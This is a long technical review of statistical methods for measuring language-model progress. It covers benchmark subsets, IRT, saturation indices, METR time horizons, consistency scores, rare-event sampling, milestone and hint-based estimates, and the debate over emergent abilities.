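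Using this threshold also means taking the full benchmark's score as correct, although the benchmark is itself a sample of possible questions and some of its answer keys may be wrong. When a subset and the full benchmark rank two models half a point apart in different orders, the full benchmark may be the one in error. Yauney and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing questions from one half of each benchmark and predicting the order of models on the other half. For subsets chosen from a benchmark as a whole, the thresholds rose by at most half a point on the three larger benchmarks. The subsets were therefore not just reproducing quirks of particular questions, though this check would miss any flaw common to both halves.

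### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

In all these tests, the new models came from the same pool as the source models. The strongest model in the MMLU-Pro data scored 59%, well below what leading models score now. But a developer looking for early gains is usually testing a model that may be better than every model used to choose the questions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this case directly in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and allowing 50 questions per new model. In one set of trials, they split the models into sources and new models at random. In the other, they used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as new models. The table gives the average error in the predicted full-benchmark score, in percentage points. The regression in the second row is trained on the source models to predict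 a full score from answers to a random subset of questions.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, simple average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
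| *tinyBenchmarks*, combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, the regression cut the error by more than a third, even with randomly chosen questions. Among stronger models, though, its error was about three times that of a simple average. Using 200 questions barely reduced this error, which suggests that it came from bias rather than noise. *tinyBenchmarks* lost much less accuracy, but it no longer did better than a random sample.

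Regression can hide a new model's gains because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the models it learned from. Suppose those models average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-question sample has a standard error of about 7 points. The best simple rule is to move only about two thirds of the way from 45% to the sample score. This makes predictions more accurate for typical models. But if a new model's true score is 80% and it gets 80% on the sample, the rule will predict about 68%. A developer who compares that prediction with the previous version's full-benchmark score of 70% will see a slight loss instead of the actual ten-point gain.

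With 200 questions, this effect alone would lower the prediction by about 4 points, but Zhang and colleagues measured an average error of 11 points. The regression must also have fit patterns in particular questions that don't hold for stronger models.

Clustering can fail in a different way when many questions are too hard for every source model. Suppose all the source models fail the same 2,000 of a benchmark's 12,000 questions. The records for these questions look almost identical, so the algorithm may put them all in one group, with a single representative that counts for 17% of the score. If a new model can answer a tenth of them, its true score rises by 1.7 points. The estimate probably won't rise, because the model probably still fails the representative. If the model passes it, the estimate jumps by 17 points. A random sample of 100 questions would include about 17 of the hard ones,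 and the new model would have a better than 80% chance of passing at least one.

Selection by information has a similar weakness. If no source model passed a question, the fitting program cannot determine whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard, and the question provides almost no information about those models. A method that selects the most informative questions for them will leave it out. The questions it keeps also become less informative as models improve. In the earlier example, a question with a = 2 and b = 0 provided an information of 1 about a model at θ = 0, but it provides only 0.07 about a model at θ = 2.

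Ramprasath's results suggest that some benchmarks start out with this weakness. On MMLU and two other knowledge benchmarks, the questions gave the most information about models 1.3 to 2 standard deviations below the average ability. These results may be partly artefacts, because they depended on a few questions with estimated discriminations above 100, compared with a typical value of about 2. An extreme estimate can arise when a question happens to separate stronger models from weaker ones perfectly, since a steeper curve always fits such data better. Choosing the questions with the highest estimated discrimination therefore tends to select those whose estimates are too high by chance.

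Small sets of source models make such errors more likely. Human exams usually have many test-takers and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and thousands of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four fitting tools. The classical methods sometimes became too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve, which is often the case because many models are closely related.

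A question's properties can also depend on which models the evaluator uses to measure them. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by performance, gave each the same questions 20 times, and flagged questions where success fell unusually sharply as models got better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they flagged 4% of the questions using one family of models and 28% using a mixed set. On GPQA, they flagged 48 to 58% with every set of models they tried. A flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty, but IRT assumes that success always becomes more likely as ability rises.

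Zhang and colleagues' test may overstate the risk of using a few questions to measure small gains. They left out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, whereas a developer would normally have results from models slightly weaker than the new one. They also found that errors grew as new models became less similar to the source models, so errors should be smaller for a slightly improved version of a known model than for a model from a new generation. Polo and colleagues had already divided models by release date, which is closer to ordinary use but also a milder test, since many newly released models are weaker than the best older ones.

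### Refreshing the subset and correcting the estimate

Evaluators can reduce the loss by reselecting the questions as models improve. Ling and colleagues recommend testing each compressed benchmark on newly released models and updating it when it no longer covers the benchmark or separates models well. *Anchor Points* recommends a diverse set of source models. Each update requires running the new source models on the full benchmark, and none of them can be stronger than the strongest model available. Some methods therefore adapt the subset to the new model. They test it on a few questions, find the earlier models it most resembles, and use those models to choose the remaining questions. This won't help much if no earlier model is similar.

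Better prediction helps too, at least among similar models. Bowyer and colleagues treat the whole task as a regression problem. Their method first picks the question whose results are most informative about the total score, then adds other informative questions that overlap little with those already chosen. The regression can also learn from pairs of questions, so passing both questions in a pair may raise the predicted score by more than the sum of their separate effects. With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, the method predicted scores and rankings better than *tinyBenchmarks* and the original Anchor Points method. Adding the same kind of regression to Anchor Points made it perform comparably. But the source models and test models came from the same public leaderboards, so the results don't show that the improvement would carry over to a stronger generation of models.

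Zhang and colleagues suggest a correction that still works when the predictions are bad. The evaluator draws n of the benchmark's N questions at random, uses earlier models' answers to predict how the new model will do on every question, and calculates

estimate = s + (1 − n/N)(u − t)

where s is the new model's actual score on the sample, t is its predicted score on the sample, and u is its predicted score on the other questions. The last term adjusts for a sample that happens to be unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model passes 72% of 50 questions drawn from 10,000, and the predictions were 66% for those questions and 62% for the rest. The sample seems to be about 4 points too easy, so the estimate becomes 68%. If every prediction is 20 points too low, the error cancels out, because it affects t and u equally. If the predictions contain no useful information, the adjustment is close to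 zero on average.

This corrected estimate, shown in the last row of the table, beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even when the new models were stronger. But it reduced the error by only 12.6% with 50 questions, about as much as adding 30% more questions would, and by only 2.3% with 200. Zhang and colleagues argue that doubling a random sample beats every method they tested, even among similar models. Their own averages don't quite support this, since 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points and 50 questions with a regression gave 2.9. Still, doubling the sample is simple and works just as well for a model unlike any before it.

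A developer comparing two versions of one model often already has an excellent predictor, the old version's answers to the full benchmark. With those answers as the predictions, the estimated gain is exactly the difference between the two versions' scores on the random sample, which is the paired comparison described earlier. This method needs no clustering, IRT or other source models, and it stays unbiased however much stronger the new version is.

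## Why do batteries miss gains near the top of their scale?

Giving two versions of a model the same random questions makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal an improvement if both already pass nearly everything. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both got perfect scores on AIME 2025, a 30-problem American school mathematics competition. By the Wilson method, 30 passes out of 30 are compatible with a true pass rate from 89% to 100%, so one model could be noticeably better than the other despite their identical scores.

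### How little an easy item adds

A model three units of ability above the difficulty of an item with a discrimination of 1.5 passes that item 98.9% of the time. By the information formula given earlier, the item provides about one twenty-third as much information about this model as about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The last column gives the number of separate items per model that an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a unit.

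| Model's ability above item difficulty | Pass rate | Items worth one well-matched item | Items per model to detect a half-unit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 115 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.7 | 240 |
| 2 | 95% | 5.5 | 890 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 23 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 101 | 16,800 |

Batteries miss gains near the top of their scale because, as the pass rate approaches 100%, the gain in the score shrinks faster than its standard error. The small standard error can still make an easy battery look precise. A half-unit increase in ability raises the pass rate from 50% to 68% on well-matched items, but only from 98.9% to 99.5% on items three units too easy. The gain on the easy items is about 31 times smaller, while the standard error of the difference is only about five times smaller. A developer whose items are this easy would do better to write 115 harder ones than 3,800 more of the same kind.

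### False ceilings

Mistakes in a benchmark can put its ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. The mistakes also make progress look smaller. Suppose one model fails 2% of the questions with correct keys and its successor fails 1%. The successor makes half as many errors, but the score rises only from about 93% to 94%, and recorded failures fall by only a seventh. An evaluator who didn't know about the wrong keys would think both models still had plenty of room to improve.

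Broken tasks have the same effect on agent benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The report found that many of the tasks models often failed had automated tests that rejected working solutions. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 had documented quality problems. These included wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but also leaks of test questions into training data, which raise scores.

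A paired comparison gives some protection against broken items, since an item that both models fail doesn't favour either. But someone has to read the failed items to find out how much room is left for improvement. This is fairly quick near the ceiling, because a model that scores 94% on 1,000 items has only 60 failures to check. Sometimes real failures remain after the broken items are corrected. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which leading models still failed about 0.1% of the questions in GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, after researchers fixed its labels.

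### When a longer battery helps

Near the ceiling, a long battery is useful mainly because it may contain a few hard items that a short one leaves out. For example, a battery might have 950 items that every recent model passes and 50 hard ones. An older model passes 10 of the hard items, and a newer model passes the same 10 and 15 more. The score rises only from 96% to 97.5%, but 15 new passes with no new failures are easily significant by McNemar's test. A random subset of 100 items would contain one or two of those 15 on average, and the test needs at least six to show a significant gain. The subset would miss the gain more than 99% of the time.

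The 50 hard items alone would detect the gain as well as all 1,000, with a twentieth of the testing. An evaluator who has to shorten a battery for strong models should therefore cut the easy items before the hard ones, including hard items that no earlier model has passed. If the battery has no hard items, making it longer helps only a little, as the table shows.

### How common is saturation?

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which they drew from developers' reports and widely cited papers. By their definition, a saturated benchmark has top scores that are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They measure saturation by taking the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a leaderboard and dividing it by the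 standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, they calculate a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how one calculates the noise. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. If its top scores are near 90%, a 2.5-point gap between first and fifth place counts as high saturation, even though that gap is about six standard errors by the usual formula. When the researchers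 used the actual number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can get a high index when all the leading models do equally badly. The result is good evidence that leading models have similar scores on many benchmarks, but weaker evidence that half of those benchmarks can no longer detect a gain.

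Akhtar and colleagues then compared saturation with 14 properties of the benchmarks to see which design choices delay it. Age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which gives a lower index under the formula.

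Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard still separated the top models in the leaderboard data. Open-ended answers, questions in several languages and templates that generate many versions of a question made no clear difference. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

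Tests of hacking skill seem to have saturated especially fast. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily beat older tests, which rely on scripted challenges or hunts for known bugs. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks useless. This is one executive's account, not a controlled measurement. When models reach the ceiling of such tests, developers turn to harder and longer ones.

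### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time instead of a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models then had horizons of around 110 minutes.

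For most tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors try the task and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model gets six runs at each, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage and not how long it works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

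The scale itself has no top, so a battery's limit is set by its longest tasks. Suppose that these take 20 hours and that a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If the model passes five out of five, the Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from 57% to 100%. This puts its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, above 26 hours, with no upper limit. If it passes 30 out of 30, the lower limit rises to about 156 hours, but there is still no upper limit. The evaluator needs tasks that the model can't yet do, because only failures can provide an upper limit.

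A shortage of long tasks had already affected the results in 2025. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a horizon of 59 minutes despite passing about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. The essay objects that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for that year's models.

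In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals, but they soon widened again with the next generation of models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, which Understanding AI, a newsletter, attributes to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

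That upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in METR (2026)'s suite, where no task took over 30 hours. The limit therefore depends on the assumption that the fitted curve continues in the same way beyond the longest task. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. Even if that figure were exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 would allow anything from almost no improvement to a 13-fold one. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

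Running each task more times wouldn't have helped much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third and failed every run on another third. As with ordinary questions, evaluators need new tasks more than repeated runs.

The analysis also matters more when few tasks determine the result. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Refitting cannot show the shape of the curve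 beyond the longest task.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar problem with a different suite, which tests models without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra passed so much of the suite that the paper could only narrow the model's time horizon to between 8 minutes and 1 hour.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, longer than anything in the previous suite. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing experts on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive.

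Using estimated rather than measured human times distorts the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that ordinary uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when comparing them. The analysis couldn't rule out a bias that grows with task length, which could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best contractors.

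### Measuring consistency after accuracy saturates

A model that passes nearly every item can still improve by failing less often, which matters for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model can't recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

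Asking the same question in several wordings can reveal such gains. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave 21 models several wordings of 902 GSM8K questions. The median model answered 93.8% correctly in the original wording but scored 77.8% on a measure of reliability across wordings. Of the questions the median model answered correctly in the original wording, it missed 18% in at least one other wording. This share ranged from 8% to 82% across the models, so consistency still separated them clearly.

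*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 easy questions in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. Many involve images, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

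These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. This filter was a sensible way to avoid an immediate ceiling, but it makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions.

A consistency score can also make a gain look bigger without making it easier to detect. If tries are independent, a model that passes 97% of them passes four in a row 89% of the time, and a model that passes 99% does so 96% of the time. The difference grows from 2 points to about 7.5. But 544 single tries make only 136 groups of four, so the noise grows too, and the difference is about 2.4 standard errors with either score. The extra information in a consistency test comes from the additional attempts and variants, which, unlike an average, show whether a model's failures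 are scattered or always fall on the same questions.

Very rare failures require a different approach. If a model fails once in 100,000 tries, Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size would take about 10 million random tries. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% reliability for a similar reason. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

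Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed by looking for failures where they were most likely. They changed the names and numbers in templates for GSM8K-style problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The model answered each problem several times, and they used its most common answer. The remaining failures followed patterns. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from problems containing the fraction 2/7.

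One method starts with random problems, notes which ones the model fails, and then draws more problems with names and numbers similar to those in the failed ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each failure by the problem's original chance of selection divided by its new chance. If a fraction appears in 1% of all problems but in 50% of the new sample, each failure on a problem with that fraction counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many model answers as this method to reach the same precision.

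This method let Kim and colleagues distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of problems and another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference. Random sampling would need about 52,500 problems per model, each answered 16 times, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The method reduces the sample needed only when failures cluster and a generator can produce endless problems with known answers. The researchers tested only three small models and left out model-template pairs with too few failures to measure. If the first random sample contains no failures, the method cannot direct later sampling, so a much more reliable model would again require a very large sample.

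## How can a battery detect progress before a model completes the task?

A model that completes a difficult task on 1% of its attempts will usually score zero in a short test, just like a model that can't do the task at all. If attempts are independent and the success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A run of failures still puts an upper limit on the success rate. The 95% limit is the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, and it is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

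| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | 95% upper limit on the rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A developer who sees no successes in ten attempts can't rule out that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. Comparing two models that rarely succeed takes even more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold rise in the success rate, from 0.1% to 1%, a developer needs more than 1,000 attempts per model.

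How the evaluator spreads attempts across tasks also matters. One model might always complete the same 3 tasks out of 300 and never the others, while another completes each of the 300 on 1% of its attempts. Both average 1%, and a single attempt per task won't tell them apart, but the second model could complete all 300 with enough retries.

### Sampling until something works

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used an extreme amount of repeated sampling. They had a model answer each problem until r of its answers were correct, and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K is the total number of answers. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at around 100,000 answers if the model still hadn't succeeded.

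Researchers trained two series of small language models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models' results to predict the largest one's. Ordinary tests would have scored some of the smaller models at zero, but sampling many answers to each problem revealed success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the largest model in one series, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their other three predictions were less accurate, missing by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true value.

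If an evaluator stops at the first success and estimates the success rate as 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, the estimate is too high on average because an early success makes 1/K very large. If the true rate is 1%, the average of 1/K is about 4.7%. The evaluator can remove this bias by stopping at the r-th success, with r at least 2, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

With this many samples, lucky guesses can look like skill. In a task that asks for a film title described by emojis, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, since a model might produce them by chance. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Long tasks are also a problem, because a developer can generate 100,000 short answers but can rarely complete 100,000 agent runs that each take hours.

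Newer methods need fewer samples because they copy promising unfinished attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers at once with equal weights. At intervals, the method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, then copies or discards answers so that each group gets about the same number of continuations.

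Suppose that 5 of 100 partial answers look promising. The method continues 50 copies of the promising answers and 50 of the rest. The promising copies share the original 5% of the weight, so each counts for 0.1%. If 10 of them succeed and no others do, the estimated success rate is 1%.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the answers, but poor groupings save little or nothing. Liu and colleagues tested the method on unsafe outputs such as toxic stories, where it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from physics, adaptive multilevel splitting. To use either method on an agent task, an evaluator would need to copy the agent's whole working environment partway through and have some signal of which attempts are going well.

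### Scoring the steps of a long task

Scoring each step of a task may reveal a gain that is hard to see in the completion rate. Suppose a task has eight independent steps and a model passes each one 60% of the time. It then completes the whole task 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the completion rate to only 5.8%.

An evaluator who counts only complete successes needs about 330 runs per model to detect this gain 80% of the time, according to the formula for separate samples. Testing the steps separately takes about 350 step attempts per model, or 44 at each step. If a complete run takes as much work as eight steps, the step tests take about as much work as 44 complete runs. The saving is smaller if runs stop at the first failure, because a run by the weaker model then lasts only about 2.5 steps on average, but the step tests still take less than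 half as much work.

Recording where each full run fails would also help. In this example, about 130 runs per model would be enough. But only 3% of the weaker model's runs reach the last step, so this approach provides little information about the later steps. To test those steps properly, the evaluator has to start the model from a prepared state with the earlier steps already done.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent and that each begins from a correct state. Real attempts often break both assumptions. A model might pass one step with messy code that makes the next step harder. A single hidden factor, such as whether the model has understood the goal, might also determine the result of every step. If a model passes each of two steps 10% of the time, it would pass both 1% of the time if the steps were independent. But if it always passes both or neither, it passes both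 10% of the time.

A model can also earn more partial credit without getting any closer to completing the task. If its success rate on each of seven of the eight steps rises from 60% to 90%, but it always fails the eighth, its average step score rises from 53% to 79% and it still never completes the task. An evaluator should therefore report the score for each step as well as the average.

### Milestones and real success rates

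*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses step scores to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. It divides a task into ordered milestones. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, the agent must download software, create the wallet and generate an address. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

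Testing each milestone separately can make the estimate much more precise. If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, the true success rate for the whole task is 0.25%. A hundred complete runs give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, twice the rate itself. A hundred attempts at each milestone give a standard error of 0.16 percentage points and use roughly the same resources if each milestone is half the task.

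Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked such estimates against real success rates. They chose ten agent tasks with a clear sequence of steps, most of them from the GAIA benchmark, and tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent also submitted the right result for every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for just one task.

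When runs were scored only on the final answer, the true success rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it. In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent got the right final answer in 79% of runs. An agent can skip a milestone, complete the steps in a different order or solve the problem another way. In a task about running speeds, for example, the agent worked in marathons per hour, while the milestone was in kilometres per hour.

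The estimate also depended on the starting state. In one task, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 attempts, and all seven solutions were poor. Starting the next milestone from these solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The true rate was about 1%.

Milestone scores may still be useful for comparing two versions of a model if they underestimate both equally. But a new version may improve by finding a different route to the solution, and the milestones would then miss the gain. Milestone scores are also a poor basis for ruling out a danger, because they tend to underestimate what the model can do.

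*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. It reanalyses a record from Phuong's paper in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of passing all four in a row is at most about 0.006%. Ten failed runs of the whole task would only limit the chance to 31%. The milestone limit is so much lower because it assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that it does no better in real use than from the prepared states. The test doesn't check these assumptions.

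The conclusion also depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports a chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports this for only up to 10 attempts. An agent that saves its files as it works is probably closer to the second case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that evaluations may allow fewer attempts, less computing power and weaker tools than later users will have.

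### Hints and expert help

Graded hints can reveal progress when a model can't pass even the first milestone. The evaluator prepares a series of hints, from vague to detailed, and records the vaguest one that lets the model succeed. For example, an older model might find a security flaw only when a hint names the faulty function, while a newer model might need only the name of the file.

Measuring progress by the hint a model needs assumes that stronger hints make the task easier for every model. A hint based on the task author's solution may not help a model that is trying a different approach, and a detailed one may give away the only hard part. A model that succeeds half the time with the first hint will also seem, by chance, to need a stronger one in half of all tests, so each level needs several fresh attempts. The hint level is only a ranking, so moving from the third hint to the second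 may be a much larger gain than moving from the second to the first, and neither step can be converted into a success rate.

Phuong and colleagues tried to turn expert help into a success rate. In their expert best-of-N method, the model proposes N possible actions at each step, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert then picks the first action on the list that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

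1/(i(i + 1))

Choosing the first action at one step and the third at the next gives 1/2 × 1/12, or about 4%. But the factor for each step is never more than one half, even when every proposed action would work. A model that could complete eight easy steps without help would still get an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task they tested and had little relation to the real success rates. On a simple task that involved repeatedly doubling a number, the estimate was 0.4%, but the model succeeded in 96% of complete runs. They also had the expert count how many of ten proposed actions at each step would make progress, then multiplied those shares across the steps. This came much closer to the true rates, although it assumes that a model never recovers from an action the expert rejects. Both methods require an expert to read many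 proposed actions at every step.

As a last resort in Phuong's method, an expert writes a complete solution, and researchers calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. This requires no successful attempts by the model, but the result can be far below its actual success rate. If a solution has 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives each a 95% probability, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.004%. The model might still solve the task often with different wording or a different approach.

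### Does all-or-nothing scoring create sudden jumps?

In 2022, researchers popularised the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If such jumps are real, tests of smaller models may not predict them. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps usually result from how the tests are scored.

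Their explanation is the same calculation as in the eight-step task. If a model has to get five tokens right and its success rate per token rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its rate for the whole answer goes from 3% to 59%:

| Success per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true, but the calculation matched the pattern they found. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped at the largest size, but performance improved smoothly when they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy.

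"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reviewed claimed jumps in ability on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This evidence would be stronger if the paper had compared that figure with the share of all results that used those rules. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the same tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to each option.

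Researchers have since disagreed about how much this explains. Hu and colleagues object that a smooth alternative score doesn't explain a sudden rise in the score people care about, such as the share of programs that work. Their sampling method made progress visible on that score, but on some tasks growth still sped up as models got larger. On five of eight tasks that required following unusual patterns in a prompt, success grew faster than their formula allowed. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 tries.

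Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds in performance that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared each model's scores on 12 datasets with its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and the school maths set GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

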